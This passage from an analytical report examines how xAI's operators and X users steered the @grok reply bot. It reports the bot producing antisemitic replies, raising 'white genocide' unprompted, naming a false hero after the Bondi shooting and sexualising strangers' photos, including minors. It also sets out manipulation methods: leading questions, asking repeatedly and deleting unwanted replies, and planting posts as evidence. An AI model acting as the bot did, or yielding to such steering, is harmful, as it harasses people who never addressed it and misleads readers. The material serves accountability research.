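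The researchers point out that 0.09% is a lower bound, because X or xAI may have deleted the worst replies before anyone collected them. Nobody outside the company knows how many, if any, were deleted. The true number of toxic replies would be 732 if half had been deleted, and 3,660, or about 0.9% of all replies, if nine out of ten had been.

The empty row for attacks on identity shows how incomplete the collection is. It covers July, when the bot posted antisemitic replies that newspapers around the world quoted, but Detoxify flagged none. One likely reason is that the replies had been deleted. Another is that the researchers took about 150 conversations from each six-hour period that month, so they would have sampled only about 400 from the relevant 16 hours.

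Detoxify may have missed some hateful replies too. It scores the words of a reply, and "every damn time" looks like mild swearing to anyone who doesn't know the meme. A polite paragraph about who runs Hollywood would probably also score low. For languages other than English, the researchers used a version meant for six languages. Polish isn't among them, though Poland was one of the countries that objected to the bot's posts in July. The count is therefore a better measure of swearing than of hatred, and requesters wanted some of that swearing.

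Migliarini and colleagues also compared the bot's replies with people's replies in the same threads. After allowing for differences between threads, they found that the bot's got about 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies. They suspect that its neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off. An operator who saw figures like these might well tell the bot to sound more human and be more engaging, as one of the instructions blamed in July did.

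### When the operator does the steering

Operators can change a bot's replies far more easily than any crowd can. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at the reasoning it displayed. They found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed on X that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone. xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

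The change in May was more obvious. @grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that the country is persecuting its white farmers. When one user asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate, @grok discussed farm murders and did not mention baseball. xAI said on 15 May that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Engadget, someone made the change at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time.

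Before xAI gave its explanation, the computer scientist Mark Riedl suggested to 404 Media that the company might have retrained the model too heavily. But the replies stopped within hours, which is more consistent with an edited prompt than with retraining, because an operator can restore a prompt immediately.

In May the bot brought up the same subject wherever people called it, while in July its worst replies picked up the subjects and hostility of particular threads. Outsiders can use this difference as a rough test when a bot misbehaves. If the same oddity turns up in unrelated threads, the operator has probably changed something. If the misbehaviour follows the mood of each thread, the crowd is probably involved, though an instruction to copy the mood may also contribute.

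The public can also steer a bot by complaining to its owner. In June an X user objected that Grok was too progressive for saying that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Musk agreed, accused the bot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the bot's answers then changed. In May, when asked which side had been more violent since 2016, it had declined to choose. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

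In July Musk called another of Grok's answers "idiotic", according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*. The bot had named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. By the next morning its answer had changed to low fertility, one of Musk's regular themes.

This route gives very few people great power, because a troll who provokes the bot affects one thread, while a complaint that Musk takes up can change the answers for everyone on X. On 21 June, Musk also directly asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. It is unknown whether xAI trained on any of them.

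The New York Times tested the effect of the prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under the instructions xAI had used on different dates. By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes. Prompts are evidently an imprecise way to adjust a model's politics. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

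The newspaper asked its questions outside any thread, so its results reflect the operator's influence but not the crowd's. The method also depends on having the right prompts, and the public record lacked at least one line that xAI later blamed for the worst replies. The test may therefore have understated how much the bot's instructions had changed that week.

When users asked Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions and should find out what the company or Musk had said. On 15 July the company added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, to stop searches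 from bringing back "MechaHitler".

### Whether the published prompts are still a guide

After the replies about South Africa, xAI promised to keep its published prompts up to date. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies that November and found that only xAI and Anthropic published their system prompts. xAI's files included a separate prompt for the bot on X.

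Because xAI published Grok's system prompts, journalists spotted the changes of 6 July within a day or so, and the New York Times could test old versions of the bot. But the public could not read the most damaging changes of 2025 in advance.

| Change in 2025 | Could the public read it at the time? | What the bot then did |
|---|---|---|
| February: ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | Yes, by questioning the bot | Left them out when asked who spread misinformation |
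| May: give a set response on a political topic | Not in any published file | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated threads |
| 6 July: don't avoid politically incorrect claims | Yes, in the published prompts | Gave more right-wing answers |
| 7 July: old lines on tone and offence return | No | Praised Hitler |
| 15 July: don't rely on Musk's stated views | Yes, in the published prompts | Effect not measured |

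Willison thought the main weakness was that xAI copied its prompts to the public site by hand. He recommended software that would publish each new prompt automatically when the company put it into use. This would catch most oversights, but it would miss instructions that other code adds before the prompt reaches the model, unless xAI published the complete text that the model receives. The old lines seem to have come back through such added instructions in July.

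By the end of May 2026 the files were still public, but nobody had changed them for six months, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects. xAI released new models during 2026, and the bot's instructions are unlikely to have stayed the same. The published prompts are probably best read as a record of 2025.

Even current prompts would show only part of what an operator can change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (September 2026) tested several companies' models in private conversations rather than public threads. It found that only Grok's answers about gun control followed the position the user had taken on abortion. It also found large differences between releases. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. The study could not determine whether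 xAI had intended the change.

These results suggest that a Grok model can still adapt its opinions to the user a year after xAI removed the instruction to copy people's tone, but they don't show how the @grok account behaves. Outsiders can no longer test how much of the bot's behavior in July 2025 came from the model itself, because xAI has since withdrawn Grok 3, the model it was running on at the time.

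## What people ask a public bot to settle, and how well it answers

Most people who tag a public reply bot want to know something or want the bot to back them up in front of other people, not to make it swear or praise a dictator. The crowd still influences the answers, because requesters choose and word the questions, and strangers' posts may supply the evidence.

### What people use @grok for

Two research teams have studied large samples of exchanges with @grok. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 pairs of requests and replies, in many languages, between 7 March and 28 May 2025. Mei and colleagues collected 41,735 interactions in English between 15 August and 17 November, sampling about 500 a day and taking more from the bot's busy hours. Both teams used language models to sort the exchanges and compared the results with human judgements on small samples.

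Bobek and colleagues assigned each request a single purpose. Requests for information made up 36.6%, and another 17.8% asked the bot to check a claim. In 12.5%, people wanted an opinion, a ruling on who was right, or help with an argument, and 9.9% were jokes or other playful requests. Only 0.4%, roughly 700 requests, counted as harassment. That figure may be too low, because an insult framed as a joke could have counted as humour, and the team had to leave out exchanges where somebody had deleted the request or the reply.

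Mei and colleagues assigned each interaction one of ten social roles, based on what the requester seemed to expect of the bot and what was happening in the thread.

| The bot's role | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | It answers a question, such as the name of a song | 34.6% |
| Advocate | It supports something the requester has said | 19.4% |
| Adversary | It disagrees with somebody, who often argues back | 12.2% |
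| Truth arbiter | It rules on a disputed claim | 11.2% |
| Platform guardian or insider | It defends good conduct on X, or gives information about X and its users | 8.3% |
| Advisor | It gives advice or an opinion | 0.6% |
| Creative partner, stooge or research subject | It helps to invent something, takes abuse as somebody's puppet, or answers questions about itself | About 14% |

The bot acted as an advocate, an adversary or an arbiter in 42.8% of interactions. People use private chatbots in these ways much less often, and ask them for advice far more. The split between oracle and advocate is uncertain, because the researchers who sorted exchanges by hand often disagreed about whether a requester wanted information or support for their side of an argument.

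More than a third of the exchanges in both studies were about politics. Among requesters whose profiles showed a strong interest in political conflict, the advocate's share rose to about 31%.

People usually call the bot after an argument is well under way. The median request in Bobek and colleagues' data came 5.2 hours after the thread began, and the bot answered it in under three minutes. Mei and colleagues found that requests deep in a thread were more likely to involve fact-checking or debate, while requests that opened a thread were more often for opinions or something creative.

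Replies in the spring sample also had small audiences, with a median of 44 views, and about 95% of the autumn replies had no reposts after two days. But some requesters quote the bot's earlier replies in later arguments, so some answers stay in use longer than their view counts suggest.

In the spring sample, 76.8% of requesters appeared only once, and the most active 1% made 8.56% of the requests. The true share of one-time users must be lower, because the team sampled replies instead of following people, so someone who called the bot ten times may appear once. People who return seem keener on arguing, as debate accounted for 18.6% of requests from those who appeared more than once and 10.3% from those who appeared once.

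### Enlisting the bot in an argument

Requesters who want the bot to take their side can word the question to invite agreement. Mei and colleagues found many requests that began with phrases like "isn't it the case that" or "am I not right that".

Two people might argue about whether a town's lower speed limit has made its roads safer. One tags the bot and asks, "Isn't it true that accidents fell in the first year?" If they did, the bot can truthfully say yes. The person who asked then has a public endorsement, although accidents may have risen again in the second year. The other person could get an equally truthful answer by asking about that year.

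Requesters can also tag the bot under an opponent's weakest post, and some in the study gave it a link to a source that supported their case. An answer based on that source may describe it fairly but still mislead readers about the wider evidence.

Other users build up to the answer they want in steps. One asked @grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it was relevant to people mentioned in a birthday book made for Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. The first request was harmless, but it introduced the idea of guilt by association before any names came up.

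Another person kept asking for lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19. Each reply answered a narrow question, and the person used them together to make a much broader point. Even if every name was correct, the lists would not show how the campaigners' death rate compared with anyone else's.

People who think a stranger is wrong can also avoid an awkward confrontation by tagging the bot and having it say so. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examines this use. Asking the bot may keep a correction civil, but it also lets people start a dispute without giving their own reasoning.

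Users also choose which posts the bot judges. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied English-language fact-check requests on X to @grok and a rival bot from the search company Perplexity. People who used @grok were more likely to be Republicans, while more Democrats used Perplexity's bot. Supporters of both parties more often asked for checks on posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Even if a bot judged every post fairly, its verdicts would therefore fall more heavily on Republicans, partly because of which posts people asked it to check.

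Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy in @grok, meaning a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The bot often defended its answers with phrases such as "I stand by the facts" and explained the evidence again. Some people then argued with it at length, and others called it a mouthpiece for Musk or the mainstream media.

This finding comes from reading about 1,000 exchanges within their threads, and the researchers did not measure how often the bot gave way. They also did not test whether its answer changed when the same claim was put to it from opposing sides. The sample dates from after xAI rewrote the bot's instructions in July 2025, so it may not describe how the bot behaved in the spring.

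The researchers also noticed that @grok would apologise and change its view when it concluded that it had relied on a biased source. That is sensible if the source is poor, but it also lets a determined user get around the bot's resistance by attacking the source instead of the claim. A willingness to disagree also doesn't help much with the question about the speed limit, because the honest answer is yes.

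### When posts become the evidence

A bot that searches live posts can mistake repetition for confirmation. If 200 accounts repeat a rumour that a bridge has collapsed within ten minutes of each other, and someone asks the bot whether it's true, its search returns a page of posts that all agree. A reporter would ask whether any of the posters had seen the bridge or they had all copied one post, but the bot may count the posts as separate reports. It will probably find nothing that contradicts them, since newspapers don't report that a bridge is still standing until the rumour has spread.

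The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates disinformation, collected about 130,000 of @grok's posts on the war between Israel and Iran, covering four days early in the conflict in June 2025. Nearly half concerned misinformation and verification, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025).

One AI-generated video that appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins reached 6.8 million views. The man who uploaded it insisted it was real and challenged people to check it with @grok. When he tagged the bot himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". People then tagged the bot beneath the post 353 times and got 312 replies.

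Those replies varied widely, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed and others confirmed damage. Several cited a real missile attack on the airport in May by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. In other replies, the bot placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and it said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

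Early on, 31% of the replies accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Such inconsistency helps anyone who wants a particular answer, because they can keep asking. If each request has a chance *q* of producing the wrong answer, and the requests are independent, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A person needs only one favourable reply to take a screenshot. With *q* at 31%, three attempts would give a 67% chance of getting at least one, and five would give 84%. But requests in one thread aren't fully independent, since the bot may read its own earlier replies, and the airport video was an unusually bad case.

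The answers improved after a note appeared beneath the video through Community Notes, X's system for volunteer-written corrections. X shows a note only if contributors who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful. The earliest sign of the note was at 2:39 p.m. New York time, and @grok began citing it a minute later. It used the note 67 times to state that the video was not authentic, although a few replies still called the footage real.

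So evidence from the crowd both misled the bot and corrected it. Unlike an ordinary post, however many people repeat it, the note had gone through a process meant to test whether people who usually disagree could accept it.

Accurate news can mislead the bot too. When people asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, @grok said several times that it appeared real, citing CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported strikes on Israel, which made the video plausible. But they had not reported that this footage was genuine, and the bot needs evidence of where a video came from to check it.

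The bot didn't always accept popular claims. More than four million people saw a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The claim's author had earlier posted it as an April Fool's joke. In more than 170 replies, the bot consistently said that it could not verify the claim. DFRLab could see the bot's replies but not its search results, so it is unclear why the bot did not accept this rumour but fell for the airport video.

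The spread of a false name after the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025 is easier to trace. Two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration, and a video showed a bystander, Ahmed Al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the attackers. A new website that imitated an Australian news outlet's address falsely named him as Edward Crabtree, an IT specialist. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* lists several prominent accounts that disputed Al Ahmed's identity on X, where many people objected to the idea of a Muslim immigrant as the hero.

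@grok then repeated the invented claim. ACS's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that the bot named Crabtree when asked about the rescue and played down legitimate reports about Al Ahmed. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1307*, the bot cited a fake news article as its source for the name.

The bot later confirmed Al Ahmed's identity and attributed the "misunderstanding" to "viral posts", according to ARY News' *Grok falsely identifies hero of Bondi Beach shooting*. That explanation is plausible but weak evidence by itself, because a model asked about an old mistake generates a likely-sounding reason and may have no record of what it read at the time. The citation of the fake article is better evidence that the crowd's material caused the error.

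Another of the bot's mistakes about the same attack has no obvious source in the crowd. It described the real video of the rescue as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree and a branch falling on a parked car. AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack* reports that X users attached a note to that reply confirming that the video was real. The model may have misread the images, so journalists who find a false answer during a crisis can't assume that somebody planted it.

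A public bot can pick up good sources as quickly as bad ones. Factnameh is a Persian-language fact-checking service run by ASL19, a group that works on access to information in Iran. On 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, @grok mentioned Factnameh three times. It mentioned the service 147 times the next day and 214 times the day after. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned the service 560 times in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

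Many of those replies were about a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Some X users claimed that footage of the strike came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh had traced key footage to the school, and @grok cited its findings. ASL19's figures show that a small organisation can affect hundreds of answers by publishing early in a language where few others check claims. ASL19 counted only replies that named its own service, so the figures don't measure how often the bot was right about the war overall.

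Fact-checkers can lose that influence by accident. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the software that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did. If careful publishers block the bot, a larger share of what it finds will come from less careful sources.

### How often the answers are right

The best comparison with professionals comes from Renault and colleagues. In the September 2026 version of their study, three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts that both @grok and Perplexity's bot had answered. @grok, then running on Grok 3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). These figures appear in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), which also examined @grok's verdicts.

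In the February version, which used 100 posts, @grok agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, a much wider gap than in the later version. Bobek and colleagues, writing in May, relied on the February figure when they warned about the bot's accuracy. In the later, larger sample, the bot looks about as reliable as another fact-checker, at least on posts of this kind.

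The 57.9% agreement rate is not the share of answers that were correct. Raters could choose true, false or uncertain, so some disagreements were probably between "false" and "uncertain". The fact-checkers also disagreed among themselves about two times in five, which suggests that many of the posts were hard to judge and that a bot could score poorly on this sample even if it got every easy question right.

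The February version also tested Grok through its API, which lets developers send questions to the model without going through the account on X. Rand, one of the researchers, wrote that Grok 4 agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time in this test, as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other. The improvement may be due to a newer model, the absence of a thread or the absence of the account's own instructions, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

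Wack and Warren looked at far more answers, though without professional ratings. They took a 10% sample of replies on X from January and February 2026 that tagged @grok and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true". Removing deleted posts and requests about replies left 36,675 requests about 29,294 posts. They used Anthropic's Claude to classify the bot's answers.

@grok called posts true about as often as it called them false. Of the 19,042 posts that received one of those two verdicts, it called 51.4% true. With mixed answers and refusals included, the results were 40.0% true, 37.9% false, 20.0% mixed and 2.1% declined.

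Wack and Warren conclude that people are about as likely to doubt accurate posts as inaccurate ones. They argue that fact-checkers, who mostly publish verdicts of "false", should confirm more true claims. Their conclusion assumes that @grok is right and that the people who ask are in doubt. Some may already believe the post and want public confirmation to show their opponents. The 51.4% would then partly reflect how often people use the bot to support true claims.

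The researchers checked @grok's verdicts by giving 600 sampled cases to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When that model gave a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of @grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. It also rated as accurate 100 of the 167 claims that had received a mixed answer from @grok, so @grok may hedge on many claims that are basically correct. The agreement probably overstates @grok's accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake, especially if they find the same web pages.

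X displayed Community Notes on 152 of the posts that @grok had called true, and 57.3% of those notes said the post's central claim was false. In those cases, either the bot or the note was wrong. Many of the other notes cited missing context or misleading framing, which a verdict of "true" can hide.

Readers often can't check @grok's answers. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. Without a source, a reader can't tell whether "reports" means a news agency with people at the scene or a few hundred posts copying one another. Requiring the bot to name its source would let someone notice when it cites a fake article, as it reportedly did for Edward Crabtree, though it wouldn't stop the bot from citing one.

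The bot also tends to answer before better evidence exists. Bobek and colleagues found that for 85.7% of posts that eventually got a helpful note, people had called @grok before the note was visible. In Wack and Warren's data, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to the bot. During the airport episode the bot used a note within about a minute, but usually no note is available when it answers.

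People may write fewer Community Notes in future. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the earlier trend to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without @grok. They found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected in the three months after the bot's launch. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how often people called @grok on a post and whether the post later got a helpful note, but that comparison can't detect a general loss of interest among volunteers. If people ask the bot instead of writing notes, it will have fewer notes to draw on, and they are among its more useful sources.

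Breaking news is still a weak point. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists confident errors by Grok about Bondi Beach, the killing of a man named Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran, and notes that X's head of product had publicly corrected the bot. Mantzarlis accepts that Grok's answers may be more right than wrong overall, but advises against trusting it on any single fast-moving story. That advice fits the evidence, since average accuracy over thousands of posts is a poor guide to whether the bot is right about one video from the past hour.

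Newer models still have this problem. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly said that an altered photograph from a White House dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, was authentic. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rejected the same picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Other companies' models also make such errors. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several chatbots about claims circulating online, both before and after it published its own articles on them.

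Renault and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Participants who saw a fact-check by one of the models moved their beliefs towards its verdict, about as much as people do in studies of professional fact-checks. When the researchers revealed that a check came from Grok, responses split along party lines, but naming Perplexity had no such effect. Replies from @grok always carry its name, so how well they help a requester persuade an opponent may depend on the opponent's politics.

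### Looking for deliberate steering

These studies show how often people bring the bot into disputes and what sort of answers they get. They are much less useful for identifying people who try to manipulate it, because an honest doubter and a manipulator can type the same words.

Wack and Warren had Claude judge whether each request was sincere, using the request and the post above it. Claude classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Many of the people who wrote these were probably mocking the post's author and didn't much care what the bot wrote. Someone trying to extract a useful endorsement would have good reason to sound sincere, so their request would most likely fall into the other 75.6%.

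Repeated asking is also hard to detect. In Wack and Warren's sample, 233 posts received both a "true" and a "false" verdict, or 1.2% of the 19,042 posts with a verdict. Most posts in the sample had just one verdict, so they could not have had conflicting ones. Since there were 23,572 verdicts in total, at most 4,530 posts could have had two or more, and at least 5% of those got contradictory answers. The sample also left out nine in ten requests, including most repeat attempts by anyone who kept asking.

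A reply apparently disappears when the requester deletes the request, so a person could ask five times, keep the answer they liked and delete the other four requests. A researcher who looked later would find one ordinary question and one answer. But people also delete posts because of typos or embarrassment, so a missing reply doesn't prove that anyone was cheating.

Planted evidence is even harder to detect in these datasets, because they contain the request, the reply and some of the thread, but not the posts and web pages that the bot found when it searched. ASL19 warns that people already plant material to steer AI answers. The Crabtree website looks like a deliberate hoax, since it had a misleading address and, according to AAP FactCheck, was set up on the day of the attack. But its creator may have wanted only to fool people and influenced @grok's replies by accident.

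xAI could investigate much of this from its own records, which should show what the bot retrieved for each answer and how often one account asked the same thing. Outsiders would have to run experiments. They could put the same harmless claim to @grok many times, vary only the wording or the posts above it, and count how often the verdict changed. To test planted evidence, they could invent a trivial fact about a fictional village, post it from different numbers of accounts, and see how many it took before the bot repeated it.

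## Requests aimed at people who never addressed the bot

Harassment accounted for only 0.4% of the requests that Bobek and colleagues classified in spring 2025. At the end of that year, people on X began asking @grok to undress strangers in photographs, and for about two weeks this was one of the bot's main uses. Most of the people pictured had not asked the bot for anything.

### Editing strangers' photographs

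@grok could alter photographs well before then. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, lists a 404 Media article from May 2025 about the bot removing women's clothes from photos in public replies. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website. Requests on X to undress people grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

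X users could get Grok to edit a photograph without asking the person in it. Shortly before 29 December, Musk announced a one-click option for editing images posted on X. Users could also reply to a photograph, tag @grok and describe the change they wanted, and the bot would post the altered picture in the thread.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for AI Forensics, draws on 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter asked for an image. Of all the mentions, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling the bot had not written the original post, so about 93% of all mentions appeared under somebody else's post. This shows how routinely people used the bot on what others had posted, but it doesn't measure abuse, since many of the calls were probably ordinary questions.

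Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that @grok posted in the same period. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, and about four in five of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. About 8,500 accounts requested the images, an average of just over two each, which suggests that the abuse came from many people rather than a few obsessive ones.

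The targets included children. About 2% of the images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not always in minimal clothing. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in bikinis, transparent clothes or similar. Most of the young people were teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves and asked the bot for a harmless change, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users, apparently men, then asked for their own versions. Under one such post they made at least five requests, some sexual and others meant to degrade the girl, and the bot carried out all of them.

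A girl who asks the bot to show her as a ballerina has requested only that edit. The men who posted later in the thread could use her photograph because the bot treated each new request as equally valid.

### How the practice spread

On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it. According to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), @grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about 14 times as many.

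The one-click option had arrived only a few days earlier, so the increase can't all be attributed to Musk's posts. A second count helps separate the two effects. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by a group that researches online abuse, gives a total of 4.6 million images starting from 29 December. If the two totals are comparable, @grok posted roughly 100,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December and nearly 500,000 a day after that. The new option probably started the rise, and most of the growth came after Musk joined in.

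The Guardian reported that roughly 500 posts collected by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin showed users coaching each other on how to word requests and suggesting further changes to pictures of women. Each altered picture appeared beneath the request that had produced it, so anyone who saw the result could copy the wording.

As users imitated one another, their requests became crueller. Futurism described people having Grok dress women in swastika bikinis, with a Holocaust survivor among the targets. According to Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration*, the bot also added a bikini to an image of the body of Renée Good, whom an immigration officer had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January. Users chose these targets partly to shock an audience, as trolls had hoped to do by getting Tay to make remarks about Hitler.

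A simple model shows why copying matters so much to an operator. Say that each altered picture leads onlookers to produce *R* more, on average. If *R* is less than 1, a single picture eventually leads to this many in total, including itself:

1 / (1 − R)

If each picture prompts an average of 0.9 more (*R* = 0.9), the total is 10 pictures, including the first. If the bot starts refusing half of all requests, *R* falls to 0.45 and the total to about 1.8. Refusing half the requests prevents about four-fifths of the pictures because a refused request produces no picture for others to copy. If *R* is above 1, the practice keeps growing until people get bored or the operator steps in. Nobody has measured *R* for @grok. News coverage and Musk's posts also brought in people who had seen no example in a thread.

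### Counting the images

Several groups tried to measure the scale of the abuse, and their figures differ widely because they counted different things. Besides the four studies already described, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour analysis by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic AI-made images of real people). Indicator quotes an early estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material.

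| Who counted | Days | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, in a random sample of 20,000 | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, based on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
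| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing, among 20,000 images | 53%; no overall total |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About one a minute |
| Trinity College Dublin researcher | Not given | Requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors | Nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts |

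Indicator gives Oh's figure of 6,700 images as a daily total, whereas Bloomberg gives it as an hourly rate. The hourly rate is much more likely to be right because it is closer to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, which averages 190 images a minute over 11 days. Oh's figure equals about 112 images a minute if it is hourly and fewer than five if it is daily.

The figures of 1.8 million and 3 million differ mostly because they use different definitions. The New York Times counted only women and called its figure conservative. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and it counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing as sexualised. Someone who asked Grok to brighten their own beach photograph could therefore have added to the Center's total.

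Neither study establishes how many people had their pictures altered against their will. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether there was an original at all. The Dublin sample included requests, but it is far too small to estimate a total from, and the researcher may have searched for abusive posts. Even if only one in ten of the New York Times' 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

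The estimates for children are less certain because they rest on few cases. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, or 0.5%, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud's 30 images were 0.15% of a different sample, a rate that would give about 7,000 if applied to the same 4.6 million. The Center's definition included pictures in ordinary swimwear, so its estimate is not a count of child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category, although some commentators have since described all 23,000 images that way.

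Outsiders also had trouble getting data. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research into such pictures by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems.

### Why serving the requester fails

Doing what the requester asks works best when the requester is the one affected by the result. Someone who asks @grok to put a stranger in a bikini has nothing to lose from the picture, and the woman in it, the only person who could object, isn't part of the exchange. The model has her photograph but no information about what she wants. Asking whether she agreed would achieve little, because the requester could lie.

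She also cannot intervene before the picture is public. Conger and colleagues reported that on 5 January one woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission", and demanded its deletion. Her followers could already have seen it by then, because the bot had posted it in her own thread. They are the people most likely to recognise her, which makes the thread an effective place to humiliate her.

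Staying off X would not have protected everyone, because anyone with a copy of a photograph can upload it. In a lawsuit described in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), three teenagers in Tennessee allege that abusers used photographs from a school yearbook and a homecoming event to make sexual images of one girl with Grok.

The size of @grok's audience turns even rare abuse into a large problem. The number of people targeted in a week is roughly:

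calls × share of calls that are abusive ÷ abusive calls per person targeted

Mei and colleagues counted about 7.1 million calls in one week of August 2025. If 0.4% were harassment, that would be 28,400 requests. If each person targeted received five, that would be 5,680 people.

A crowd that targets one person is hard to stop because each request is another chance to get past the filter. Even if a filter stops 95% of these requests, a person who faces five of them has a 23% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.95⁵). About 1,280 people a week would be harmed, or 67,000 a year. The calculation assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent and combines a share from spring with a volume from late summer, so the exact figures are unreliable.

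Written replies can do similar damage without a photograph. In July 2025, people had @grok write violent posts about Will Stancil, a political commentator. By his count, there were hundreds. A block on editing pictures would not have helped him, because requesters needed only his name.

Stancil's case is in one way easier for an operator than a request for a picture of a woman in a swimsuit. The woman may have agreed to the picture, but it is very hard to imagine anyone agreeing to hundreds of strangers publicly imagining violence against him. The bot could refuse such requests without knowing anything about the requester or asking for consent. The case is harder in another way, because a model that processes each request separately has no record of the earlier ones. Even the two hundredth reply about the same man might look like a tasteless joke, although he experiences the replies together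 as a campaign.

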